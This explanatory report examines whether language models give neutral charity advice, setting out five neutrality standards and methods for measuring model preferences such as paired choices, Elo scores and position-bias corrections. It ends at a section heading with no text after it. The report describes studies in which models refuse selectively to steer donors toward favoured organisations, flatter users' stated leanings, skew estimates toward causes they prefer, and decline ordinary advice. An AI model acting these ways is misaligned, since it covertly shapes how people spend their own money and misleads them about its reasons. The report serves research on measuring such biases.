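# Language model advice on charitable giving: how to tell neutral recommendations from the model's own preferences

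## What donors ask of a model and what neutral advice could mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, advise people who ask which charity to support, whether to give at home or abroad, and how to divide a donation. Researchers have begun to test whether this advice is neutral or reflects leanings the donor didn't ask for. To do so, they need to define neutral advice, and there are several reasonable but competing definitions.

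Donations to US charities reached $617.20 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). An estimated 20 million people, or slightly fewer, gave money on GivingTuesday 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans gave $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday as participation rose from last year* (2026). Chatbots have so far played a small part in donors' decisions. In a December 2025 survey of more than 1,500 US adults, only 7% of donors said that AI summaries had influenced their choices, according to The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* (2026). Nonprofit Tech for Good's roundup *AI marketing fundraising statistics for nonprofits* reports that 4.5% of donors use chatbots to find and research causes.

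A donor has $1,000 and is choosing among three charities: one that provides mosquito nets against malaria, one that campaigns for farmed animals, and the food bank in the donor's town. The donor asks a model which to choose and says nothing about religion, family, past gifts or anything else. Each charity is an organisation within a different cause, or field of giving: global health, animal welfare and local poverty. Comparing two charities within a cause is a rather different task from comparing two causes.

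### What charity evaluators can settle

Charity evaluators check what organisations do with donations. Charity Navigator, the largest independent evaluator in the United States, rates more than 250,000 organisations from zero to four stars using 49 indicators, according to 2001online's *Apoya una causa real en GivingTuesday*. Financial health and governance weigh heavily in its ratings. GiveWell instead searches for a handful of programmes with the highest cost-effectiveness, the amount of good done per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the cost of an anti-malaria net as about $6 and the average cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation's net programme as about $5,500. The donor's $1,000 would buy some 165 nets, and five or six such donors together could expect to prevent one death. This reasoning is close to that of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks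 to do the most good per unit of money or time, judged impartially and by evidence.

Suppose the donor had asked about two malaria charities instead. GiveWell estimates that Malaria Consortium, which supplies preventive medicine to young children, saves a life for $4,000, compared with $5,500 for nets. Because both figures measure the same outcome, anyone who doubts the order has to argue about evidence, such as how good the trials were or how closely the programme in the field resembles the one in the trial. Values could still change the order of two life-saving charities if they reached people of different ages, since GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 units of value to averting a newborn's death, 134 for a child of five to nine and 12 for a person over 80. These differences hardly matter when both programmes serve small children.

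A donor's values matter a great deal when the outcomes differ in kind. GiveWell asks its readers to compare three uses of the same money: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child's death from malaria. It compares them using units it calls moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, so even with five people to a household, the cash comes to 30. A lifetime of disability from clubfoot counts as 30, so five corrections come to 150. The death of a five-year-old counts as 134, which puts correcting clubfoot narrowly ahead. But a donor who values the child's life an eighth more highly than GiveWell does would put preventing the death first, based on the same facts.

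GiveWell has changed its own weights by much more than an eighth. In early 2019 it counted a child's death as 48 and an adult's as 85. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. They valued the lives of young children much more highly than GiveWell's staff had, and GiveWell set both weights at 100. This roughly doubled the value of a child's life relative to income, although bed nets were no more effective than before. GiveWell calls the weights "ultimately subjective", and its co-founder Elie Hassenfeld said on a GiveWell podcast in June 2025 that they are "not true in some objective sense". The organisation has since lowered its bar for programmes that raise incomes, to a level that would suit a donor who values income gains twice as much as the standard weights imply. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary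 preferences through updated methods* calls such judgements "unavoidable" for every donor, including those who never put a number on them.

The $1,000 donor faces harder comparisons than cash transfers against clubfoot treatment. Choosing between bed nets and farmed animals depends on how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human life. *Guided moral weights clarification tools*, from SoGive, an organisation that advises donors, lists benchmarks of £5,000 to save a life and £5 to avert the suffering of a single animal, a ratio of a thousand to one. Field research can show how many animals a campaign spares, but not whether that ratio should be a thousand, ten or a million.

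The nets and the food bank both help people, but those people live at different distances from the donor. A donor may hold that neighbours have a stronger claim than strangers, or that distance is morally irrelevant. GiveWell's weights vary with the recipient's age but not with how near the recipient lives, so using them means taking the second view.

A third divide, between present and future, would arise if the donor added a charity that works to prevent pandemics to these three. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper on how training stories shape the character of AI assistants, tests this kind of choice by having a model pick between a fictional charity with concrete, measurable results and one that addresses large risks with uncertain or distant payoffs. How much a small chance of a vast benefit is worth depends partly on evidence about the chance and partly on what one owes to people who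 do not yet exist.

Charity evaluators that specialize in one cause tend to be open about the limits of their recommendations. Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal welfare roughly what GiveWell does for global health, writes in its review *The Humane League* that it expects the campaigning group to be "an excellent giving opportunity" for people who want the most positive change for animals. The review gives donors who do not share that aim no reason to give.

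### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from possible continuations to which it assigns probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment in a very large body of text, which will include charity evaluations, fundraising appeals and arguments about both. They then train it further by rewarding replies that human raters, or other models applying written rules, judge helpful and acceptable. In this second stage the model learns how to respond as well as what to say, including whether to name a charity at all when someone asks.

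The operator, the company or organisation that runs the service, then adds instructions that the user usually does not see. For example, in December 2025 The Life You Can Save (2025), a nonprofit that fights extreme poverty, launched SmartAdvisor, a giving adviser that runs on ChatGPT and draws on the organisation's own website and recommended charities. If the $1,000 donor asked SmartAdvisor, the animal charity would start at a disadvantage because the organisation recommends charities that work on poverty, not because of the underlying model. Finally, the answer depends on what the user has typed, in this conversation and on some services in earlier ones, and on any web pages that the model looks up.

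Suppose the model replies that the donor should give the $1,000 to the malaria charity. At least four different reasons could lie behind that.

One is evidence of impact. Drawing on trials and cost estimates, the model concludes that nets do more good per dollar than the alternatives. Its estimate of how much good a charity does is its impact judgement, which can be mistaken. As the clubfoot arithmetic showed, comparing impact across causes requires weighting different outcomes, so "the evidence favours nets" is a complete reason only for choosing nets over another charity with the same aim.

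A model could also recommend a charity because it fits the donor's values. If the donor had written that saving children's lives matters most, recommending the malaria charity would follow fairly directly. In the bare version of the question, the donor states no values, so a recommendation presented as following them rests on a guess, perhaps based on the style of the message or on the fact that all three charities made the shortlist.

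The model may also be repeating what people most often write on the subject. Text about cost-effective giving mentions malaria nets constantly. A grant announcement from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, describes a $212 million contribution for nets and calls them "among the most cost-effective ways we know of to save a child's life". Because nets are both frequently mentioned and supported by evidence, it is hard to tell which of the two led a model to recommend them. In other cases, frequency and evidence differ. UK Fundraising's *How UK charities show up in AI search* (2026) summarises a report that scored 15 prominent British charities on how well AI search tools pick them up. Cancer Research UK got 9 out of 10 and The Salvation Army 3, although both are household names, and the report attributed part of the variation to things like research buried in PDF files. The agency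 behind the report sells services to improve such scores, and a citation in search is not a recommendation, but donors would not want file formats to determine where their money goes.

A model has a preference of its own if it consistently favours an option and neither the evidence nor the donor's values explain why. Having a preference in this sense does not require feelings. There is some reason to think that models have such preferences in general. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of twenty models from ten providers, found that they shared similar preferences over questions and work tasks, and suggested that training objectives do not easily explain many of these. But preferences among questions and tasks do not establish preferences among charities. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment, in which a model estimates a quantity after reading that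 the result will send money to a good cause or a bad one, depending on which side of a threshold it falls. The correct number does not depend on who gets the money, so if the estimate shifts towards the side that funds the good cause, something other than the facts of the question caused the shift.

The boundary between repeating common text and expressing the model's own preference is blurry, since a preference presumably comes from training text too. In practice, a recommendation based on a preference should stay the same when the donor rewords the question or the search results change, whereas one that repeats common text should change. But a recommendation of the malaria charity looks the same to the donor whichever reason produced it.

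### Five standards of neutrality

A standard of neutrality is a rule for judging whether advice is neutral. Five possible standards cover most of what people seem to mean by "neutral".

The most cautious form of neutral advice is to decline to choose. The model tells the donor that the decision is personal and picks no charity, though it may first describe what each does with $1,000. This report counts any reply that picks no option as a refusal, however informative or polite. There is a real argument for such restraint, because the money belongs to the donor and a model that talks with millions of people could shift a great deal of giving with a slight bias. GiveWell held a similar view in 2008, when it wrote that it preferred "to leave major judgment calls to our donors when practical". It later gave up that approach and adopted weights because it had to rank programmes somehow. Donors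 also have to rank their options, and a refusal leaves that to them.

Refusing to answer does not guarantee neutrality either. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models they tested refused more often when the question involved organisations that the same models had ranked low in separate queries. Refusal is neutral only when it does not depend on which charities are on the list. A model that recommends its favourites and declines to discuss the rest is steering donors, even if each refusal sounds modest.

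Treating all options equally means recommending $333 for each charity, or giving three descriptions of the same length and warmth if the donor wants to choose alone. This rule is definite and easy to audit, since anyone can check the amounts or change the order of the names and compare the answers. But the result depends on what counts as an option. If the donor lists a second malaria charity, half the money goes to malaria instead of a third, though nothing about malaria has changed. Equal division also ignores quality, so an organisation that wastes its income would get as much as one that does not. For a donor who wanted above all to save human lives, moving $667 away from the nets gives up about an eighth of a life, at GiveWell's average cost per life saved.

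An even split can itself reflect a model's preference. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, had models play dictator games, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Most models favoured equal splits, and the estimates indicated a stronger aversion to inequality than human participants show in similar experiments. The choices shifted when the researchers reframed the task, for instance by masking its social context. Dividing money between players differs from dividing it between causes, but the result is a reason not to treat a recommendation of "a third each" as proof that the model has no preference of its own.

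Following the donor's stated values comes closest to what human advisers usually recommend. Michael Thatcher, who heads Charity Navigator, told donors in Newsmax's *Expert* (2025) to "start with causes that grab you by the heart" and only then to look for evidence of results. The adviser acts for the donor, as a lawyer acts for a client. Since the $1,000 donor has stated no values, the model should first ask whether it matters to them where the people live and whether animals count. It would then recommend the food bank to a donor who puts neighbours first, and probably the animal charity to one who wants to reduce as much suffering as possible, whatever the species.

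However, people's values are often half-formed, and a model that tries to infer them can end up repeating whatever the donor last seemed to approve of. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Values also mix with factual beliefs. If a donor writes "I want to save the most lives, so I'm leaning towards the food bank", the model has to contradict the donor's belief about the food bank to serve the goal of saving lives. A mechanical reading of this standard would miss that. Developers' published rules on value questions address some of the same tension between respecting users and being candid with them.

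The standard effective altruists would choose is to recommend whatever does the most good, counting everyone's interests equally, whoever the donor is. It is appealing because the recipients have the most at stake. A net that protects a child from malaria helps that child just as much whether or not the donor has a personal connection to the disease. A person who asks where to give may also well want to know where the money would do the most good. On GiveWell's figures, the model would then recommend the malaria charity over the food bank, unless it had evidence that the food bank does comparable good per dollar.

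Whether the model should also name the malaria charity over the animal charity depends on the exchange rate between people and animals, which impartiality does not determine. Suppose two advisers accept SoGive's cost figures, but one values a person at a thousand animals and the other at ten thousand. For the second adviser, an animal charity would have to help each animal at a tenth of the cost the first would accept before it competed with saving a human life. Both advisers are impartial in that neither has a personal stake, yet they can send the $1,000 to different places. A model that presents either recommendation as neutral therefore leaves out the ethical premise the recommendation depends on. A donor who thinks that obligations begin at home could also object that this standard overrides the donor's own premise.

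Finally, a model could mirror how donors in general give, which would impose no theory of value. Giving USA reports $99.50 billion for human services in 2025, $33.02 billion for international affairs and $24.57 billion for the environment and animals. If these categories stand in for the three charities, the donor should give about $630 to the food bank, $210 to the malaria charity and $160 to the animal charity. The match is loose, since human services covers far more than food banks and the environment and animals category includes conservation.

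A model meant to mirror donors also needs a rule for which donors to count. Religion received 23% of the money in the Giving USA figures, as BBB Wise Giving Alliance presents them. Christianity Daily's *93% of Practicing Christians Donate to Charity, Far Outpacing National Giving Rate* (2026) reports that churches, parishes and temples received 50% in an American Bible Society survey of 2,649 US adults. Part of the gap must come from Giving USA's inclusion of foundations, bequests and corporations. Counting dollars also gives rich donors more weight, and this effect is growing, since BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026) describes giving as more and more concentrated among a smaller group of major contributors.

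Donors' choices also change with the news. In the last week of October 2025, when the US government cut food assistance, Charity Navigator saw giving to food banks and pantries rise by about 600%, and the head of the Houston Food Bank recalled a similar surge in Marketplace's *The economy matters for Giving Tuesday, too* (2026). A model that mirrored donors that week would have given very different advice from one that mirrored them a month earlier. Popularity is also weak evidence of merit, particularly for a donor who sought advice because the usual habits did not seem good enough.

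### How the same reply passes and fails

The table sets four possible replies to the $1,000 donor against the five standards.

| Standard | All to the malaria charity | A third to each | All to the food bank | Facts on each, no pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to choose | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Treat options equally | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes if the descriptions match in detail and tone |
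| Follow stated values | Passes if the donor puts saving lives first | Passes if the donor cares equally about all three | Passes if the donor puts neighbours first | Passes as a first step, if the model also asks about values |
| Most good, impartially | Passes unless animals weigh heavily enough | Fails if one option clearly does more good | Fails unless it does more good per dollar than nets | Fails |
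| Mirror donors | Fails | Fails | Passes if the donor wants a single pick | Fails |

No column contains only passes or only failures. If a model sends the whole $1,000 to malaria nets, a critic can call it biased and a defender can call its answer the only unbiased one, though they may agree on every fact about the model. Anyone testing a model therefore has to choose the standard before collecting the answers, because it is too easy to find one afterwards that the answers happen to meet.

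The standards also differ in which reasons can count towards a recommendation. When the model follows the donor's stated values, those values decide and evidence informs the choice. Under the impartial standard, the model uses evidence and some weighting of outcomes, which it should disclose. Mirroring comes close to letting common opinion decide. The model's own preference shouldn't count under any of these standards, so it is worth measuring separately even while people disagree about which other reasons should count.

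A model can also break every standard by switching between them. For example, it might recommend nets over the food bank because nets save more lives per dollar, but decline to choose between nets and the animal charity because such choices are personal. Together, these replies favor the malaria charity, which is recommended on impartial grounds in the first comparison and not judged on them in the second. Each reply is defensible alone, so a tester who saw only one of the two conversations would have no reason to object.

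## Measuring recommendations with paired choices and divided sums

A single conversation gives a tester one answer about one shortlist. To find out whether a model leans towards some charities, a tester needs many answers collected in the same way and a method for combining them. Testers mainly use two question formats. A paired choice asks the model to pick one of two options, and a divided sum asks it to split a fixed amount of money among several. Slama and colleagues used both formats in their study for the UK AI Security Institute. The study is a good example because they published their prompts and scoring rules, but they left a large gap by not disclosing what the options were.

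### How the study collected its answers

Slama and colleagues listed 72 "entities" across a range of topics, which form 2,556 possible pairs. They put every pair to each of five models five times, swapping the order of the two names each time, for a total of 12,780 questions per model. In each question, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and wanted to give it away, then asked the model to name the better of two entities and say nothing else. To reduce refusals, the researchers also had the user acknowledge that the decision was subjective.

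To learn whether this advice followed a stable preference, the researchers had to measure preference separately. In other conversations, which mentioned no donor or lottery, they showed the models the same 2,556 pairs and asked which entity had the most positive impact on the world. They also asked the models to rank 36 randomly chosen entities from most to least good for the world. Both questions are about doing good, so what the study calls a preference may be partly a judgement of impact. Separate conversations matter because a model that has just called one entity better may recommend it only because that answer is still in its context.

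In the last question, the researchers raised the lottery prize to $100,000 and asked the model to divide it among the same 36 entities. They used half the list because the models could not process all 72 in one query. They asked five times, with the list in random order, and took the median amount for each entity.

The researchers tested five models, which they call Models A to E, two from one provider and three from another. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the same question can produce different answers. They kept step-by-step reasoning to the minimum the providers' settings allowed, because they wanted automatic rather than deliberated responses. Many people now use models that reason at some length before replying, and the study does not show whether more reasoning would have changed the recommendations.

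A reply counted only if it named exactly one of the two entities. Otherwise the software asked again, up to 100 times. Using these retries and an opening line that committed the model to answering, the researchers got valid answers to 93.3% of Model D's paired donation questions and to more than 98% of the questions for every other combination of model and task.

### From wins to a score

The researchers turned the paired choices into Elo scores, which are ratings calculated from wins and losses. The Elo system, first used in chess, predicts how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. In the standard formula, which *UniCBE* (2025) sets out for comparing language models, player A's expected score against player B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)). Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. After a game, each player's rating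 changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, often 32.

One drawback of updating ratings after every match is that the order of the matches affects the final ratings, as *GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform for comparing generative models by votes, points out. Suppose two charities start at 1,500 and each beats the other once. After the first match, the winner has 1,516 and the loser 1,484. The first winner is now the slight favourite, so it loses about 17.5 points in the second match instead of 16, and finishes three points behind the charity that won last.

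Slama and colleagues avoided this by updating once, at the end. Every entity starts at 1,500, and after all the comparisons in a repetition its score is

1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins).

Each entity is compared with each of the 71 others once per repetition. Because all entities start at 1500, the expected total is half a win per comparison, or 35.5 wins. An entity that wins 60 of its 71 comparisons scores 1500 + 32 × 24.5 = 2,284, and one that wins 20 scores 1500 − 32 × 15.5 = 1,004. The final score is the average over the five repetitions.

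This score is just a count of wins in different units. Since the expected number of wins is the same for every entity, the formula simplifies to 364 + 32 × wins, which runs from 364 for an entity that loses every comparison to 2,636 for one that wins them all. Unlike ordinary Elo, the batch version gives no extra credit for beating a strong opponent, because it treats every opponent as rated 1,500.

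When every charity meets every other equally often, ranking them by average win rate gives the same order as the usual alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from all the results at once. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a proof that the two methods agree on the order if all competitors face the same comparisons. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats this as a familiar result about balanced schedules. A tester who can't test every pair can't rely on this result, because a charity that happened to meet weak rivals would have an inflated win rate.

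The gaps between scores are less reliable than their order. The scores 2,284 and 1,004 differ by 1,280 points, which in chess would mean that the weaker player wins about once in 1,600 games. The batch score can't be used for that kind of forecast because the gap depends on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 16 instead of 32, the gap would have been 640.

Missing answers also make the scores slightly less accurate. A win adds 16 points to an entity's starting score of 1,500, a loss subtracts 16, and a comparison without a valid answer changes nothing. If a model tended to refuse specifically when a comparison included a weak entity, that entity would have fewer losses counted and its score would be too close to the middle. At most 7% of answers are missing, so the effect on the ranking is probably small.

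### Comparing two rankings

The study's main results are rank correlations, which measure how far two rankings agree. Spearman's ρ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. To compute it for n options without ties, take the difference between each option's two ranks, square it, add up the squares, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose a tester ranks five charities twice, first by how often the model picks each one in paired choices, and then by how much money the model gives each one when it divides a sum among them.

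| Charity | Rank by wins | Rank by money | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clubfoot treatment | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Farmed animals | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pandemic prevention | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Food bank | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = .90. One swap between neighbours in a list of five lowers ρ by .10. If instead the nets fell from first place to last and the other four charities each moved up one, the squares would add up to 20 and ρ would be 0, even though those four stayed in the same order.

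### How closely advice followed preference

All five models tended to recommend the entities they had rated as better for the world. The table gives Spearman's ρ for each model.

| Model | Two preference measures | Preference and paired advice | Preference and divided sum | Two alphabetical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .92 | .94 | .91 | .9995 |
| B | .92 | .96 | .80 | 1.0000 |
| C | .91 | .98 | .90 | .9997 |
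| D | .91 | .98 | .90 | .9990 |
| E | .92 | .98 | .90 | .9997 |

The first column shows how well the two measures of preference agree, by comparing the ranking from paired preference questions with the direct ranking. They agree less closely than the paired advice and paired preference rankings do. This may be partly because the two sets of paired questions share a format and cover all 72 entities, while the direct ranking covers 36 and is based on five replies.

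The divided sum agrees with preference slightly less well, and noticeably less well for Model B. At a ρ of .80, an entity's rank typically differs by six or seven places out of 36, compared with four or five at .91. Part of the difference may be noise, because each entity's Elo score draws on up to 355 comparisons and its median amount on only five.

Two rankings can have a very high ρ and still order closely ranked entities differently. Suppose a model always sorted the 72 entities into the same four groups of 18, from best to worst, and then ordered each group at random. Two such rankings would have an average ρ of about .94, the same as Model A's paired advice. With two groups of 36, the average would be about .75. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model will recommend an entity from the top quarter of its ranking over one from the bottom quarter. They are weaker evidence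 about how it will order three charities on a donor's shortlist, which may be close together in the ranking.

Slama and colleagues also checked that the agreement did not come from the procedure. They asked the models to put the entities in alphabetical order, once in pairs and once as a single list, and processed the answers in the same way. The two alphabetical rankings agreed with a ρ of at least .999 for every model, which is equivalent to about four swaps between neighbours in a list of 36. So the models can follow instructions to order the entities, and the scoring recovers that order. The alphabetical order had almost no relation to the preference order, with ρ between .06 and .09, which rules out that the models were sorting names alphabetically when asked for their preferences.

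The control could miss a habit of picking whichever name is listed first. An alphabetical question has a right answer, and such a habit will affect choices most when a model has little else to base them on.

### The undisclosed entities

Slama and colleagues did not list any of their 72 entities, and they replaced the word for them with a placeholder in their published prompts. They balanced the list by "type of work and focus", and their instructions for classifying refusals mention an "entity/organisation", so the entities are presumably organisations. One category in those instructions covers replies in which the model rejected both options as unsuitable and suggested causes such as food banks or disaster relief instead. This is weak evidence that some of the entities were not ordinary charities.

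Without the list, the study can't show whether models favour global health over animal welfare or over the donor's local food bank. It also can't show that the result holds for ordinary charities, and the researchers acknowledge that they considered only one type of entity. Each correlation compares a model with itself, so five high values don't mean that the models favour the same things. The researchers also withheld the models' names, saying that their contribution was to method, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same systems.

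In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, a series of paired choices. The options were policies, or lives saved among people of different religions or nationalities and among animals of different species. They used some of the pairs to fit a score to each option, then used the scores to predict the model's choices in the pairs they had held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% of the time for the least predictable combination of model and subject.

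Coherent rankings have therefore been found in models that others can test, though not yet for charities. But a model's ranking doesn't necessarily affect what it does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for highly ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Researchers therefore have to measure the link between a model's ranking and its donation advice, as Slama and colleagues did.

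### The order of the options

Models often favour an option because of its place in the question. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% (GPT-3.5 with film summaries) to 92% (Llama 3.1 70B with product texts). This share can also vary between runs of the same model, as when GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a repeat of the same comparison that day.

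The usual remedy for position bias is to ask every question in both orders. A model that always picks the first-named charity then gives each charity one win. This is fair to both charities, but real indifference produces the same tie. Position bias pulls every result towards 50%, so a tester who looks only at the average will underestimate how strongly the model prefers one charity. Reporting how often the model picks the first-named charity would distinguish this bias from indifference, since an indifferent model picks it about half the time.

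A weak habit of favouring the option in one position does little harm to a ranking. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats several political science studies with models. Reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs in one study and 8.8% in another, while repeating identical requests changed it in only 1.4%, so most of the changes came from the order rather than chance. Even so, the scores from the two orders correlated at .982. The model favoured the second option in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other, so a tester can't measure the habit once and subtract it from later results.

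*DIAL* (2026) estimates the position habit and the preferences together. It gives each option a score s and adds a constant b for position. The probability that the model chooses the first option is σ(s₁ − s₂ + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With b = 0.5, the model chooses the first of two equally scored charities 62% of the time. If their scores differ by 2, it chooses the higher-scoring charity 92% of the time when that charity comes first and 82% when it comes second. Position therefore matters most when the scores are close. Setting b to zero removes the effect of position and leaves the preference, which is 50% in the first case and 88% in the second. The estimate requires some variation in the order, because if two charities always appear in the same order, no calculation can separate position from preference.

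The AI Security Institute study alternated which entity came first in each pair, but its five repetitions left a small imbalance, with one entity first three times and the other twice. Four or six repetitions would have avoided this. If a model always picked the first name and the pairs came from one fixed list, the entity at the top of the list would average 42.6 wins and score about 1,727, while the one at the bottom would score about 1,273. The preference questions and the donation questions would produce the same false ranking and agree perfectly. This cannot explain the actual results, because the direct rankings and the divided sums used random orders and still matched the paired choices.

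### Dividing a fixed sum

A paired choice records which option the model picked but not how strongly the model favored it. A divided sum includes amounts, but a rank correlation uses only their order. One model might split $100,000 among five charities as $20,200, $20,100, $20,000, $19,900 and $19,800. Another might give the same charities $90,000, $6,000, $2,500, $1,000 and $500. The two rankings agree perfectly (ρ = 1), though a donor would see these as different advice. Testers should report the amounts alongside the correlation.

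The $100,000 question also requires the model to give each entity a different amount, with more for "more useful" ones. This rules out an equal split of $2,778 each, even though treating the options equally is one of the five standards of neutrality. A model with hardly any preference can comply by varying the amounts by a few dollars, and the ranking will treat those differences as if they were thousands of dollars. Usefulness is close to what the preference questions asked about, so some of the agreement between preference and divided sums comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

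*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among up to five people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race and gender, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap in funding between racial groups grew from $36 to $121.

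Lukk also found that the format could reverse the direction of a bias. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated one appeal at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked several side by side. The appeals came from individuals, not charities, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a paired choice and a divided sum will agree, even though they did for Slama and colleagues.

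Shares of a fixed sum also depend on one another. If a model raises the malaria charity from $333 to $600 of the donor's $1,000, the other two lose $267 between them, even if the model's judgment of them hasn't changed. With three charities whose shares vary equally, the fixed total alone makes the average correlation between pairs of shares −.5. With 36 options it is only about −.03, so the problem is worst for the short lists that donors bring. A tester who reports that the malaria charity gained and the food bank lost may be counting one change twice.

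Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, faced the same problem with human donors, who could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. They repeated their analysis on each donor's shares, using a method that accounts for the negative correlations, and got much the same result. They also checked whether people gave more to charities near the top of the page, when they still had money left. Donations declined slightly from top to bottom in the first of their two experiments but not in the second. A model also writes its amounts one after another and could run down its budget in a similar way, so it is worth shuffling the list between repetitions.

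Repeating a question shows whether a model's split is stable, but not whether it suits the person who asked. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four models divided social budgets for Spain and Germany. Their shares were highly consistent across runs but responded little to the differences between the two countries. A model could likewise give every donor the same split, regardless of the values they described, and score very well on a consistency test.

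### Scoring by answer probabilities

A tester who can see the model's probabilities does not need to collect repeated answers. *Story Imprinting* used 24 pairs of fictional charities and showed each pair in both orders, labelled A and B. It asked the model for a single letter and recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. It then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1 and averaged the results.

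Suppose the malaria charity is listed first, and the model gives that charity's letter a probability of 0.72 and the other charity's letter 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 going to other ways of beginning a reply. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives the malaria charity 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80. When the order is reversed, its letter gets 0.54 and the other 0.36, which gives 0.60. The average is 0.70, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 measures how much the position and the letter matter.

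Sampling answers measures the same lean less precisely than reading the model's probabilities. If a model chooses the malaria charity with a probability of 0.70, the majority of five independent answers will still favour the other charity about one time in six. Slama and colleagues could tolerate such errors because they compared each entity with 71 others, so the errors partly averaged out. A tester with a single pair of charities would need either many more repetitions or the probabilities themselves.

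Reading probabilities works only if the provider reveals them and the model answers at once. When a model reasons first, its choice forms during the reasoning, so the tester has to go back to sampling complete replies. Rescaling also hides refusals. If a model put 98% of its probability on opening with a refusal, 1.5% on one letter and 0.5% on the other, the rescaled score would be 0.75, which looks like a fairly firm recommendation even though the model would almost never make one.

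## How the wording of the question affects refusals and answers

A donor who asks which of two charities to support may get a reply that recommends neither. Testers need the model to choose, so they add sentences to the question that make a choice more likely. Those sentences can also change which charity the model picks, and then the test no longer measures the advice an ordinary donor would get.

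### Why models decline to choose

Models differ in the reasons they give for declining. In the AI Security Institute's donation study, Slama and colleagues had a language model sort the failed replies by stated reason. For the three models from one provider, the stated reason in 63% to 77% of refusals was that the choice was personal. For Model B, from the other provider, it was neutrality in 92% of refusals. Model A comes from the same provider as Model B, but its most common kind of refusal (38.5%) gave no reason.

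Refusals presumably come from the stage of training that rewards some replies over others. Some include arguments for both sides of the question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political statements to agree or disagree with, and read 100 of the replies that picked no valid option. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were flat refusals. A summary of both sides is more useful to a donor than a flat refusal, but neither is a recommendation of where to give.

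*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compares users who ask a model for its view with users who argue for their own. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations where the user asked directly, but when the user argued, every model refused in 1% or less. A donor who writes "I'm leaning towards the food bank because people here are going hungry" may therefore get a discussion where a direct question gets a refusal. But rates of sycophancy were high in the conversations where users argued, so the model may end up just agreeing with the donor.

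The language of the question can also affect whether a model refuses to answer. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites earlier research in which Google's chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

### The subjectivity framing

Slama and colleagues found that models often refused donation questions because such decisions are subjective. They therefore used a subjectivity framing to address this reason for refusal in advance. The user said, "I understand that this is a subjective decision," and then asked for "a reasonable decision."

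Every question that drew a refusal in the paired donation task included the sentence. The researchers did not run the same questions without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the framing may also have changed the answers by giving the models "implicit permission" to bring their own preferences into the advice. A donor who calls the decision subjective and wants an answer anyway seems to be inviting an opinion, whereas one who only asks which charity to support could want evidence, or help in working out what they value. The researchers put nearly the same concession into the questions they used to measure preference, so it could have pushed both sets of answers in the same direction and made them agree more closely.

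The framing can't explain all of that agreement, because the question about dividing $100,000 didn't include it and the amounts still tracked the models' preferences. However, asking for more money to go to "more useful" entities also invites the models to judge.

In an informal test in May 2026, a tester asked chatbots what the best jobs are, "morally speaking", and typically got hedging with no concrete advice. When the tester added "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment", all ten model configurations named specific careers. The tester didn't count how many replies hedged without the added sentence. That sentence combines an acknowledgment of disagreement with an instruction to pick, and either might have been enough. The same tester got concrete answers to a question about giving money away without adding any such sentence.

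### How refusals follow preference

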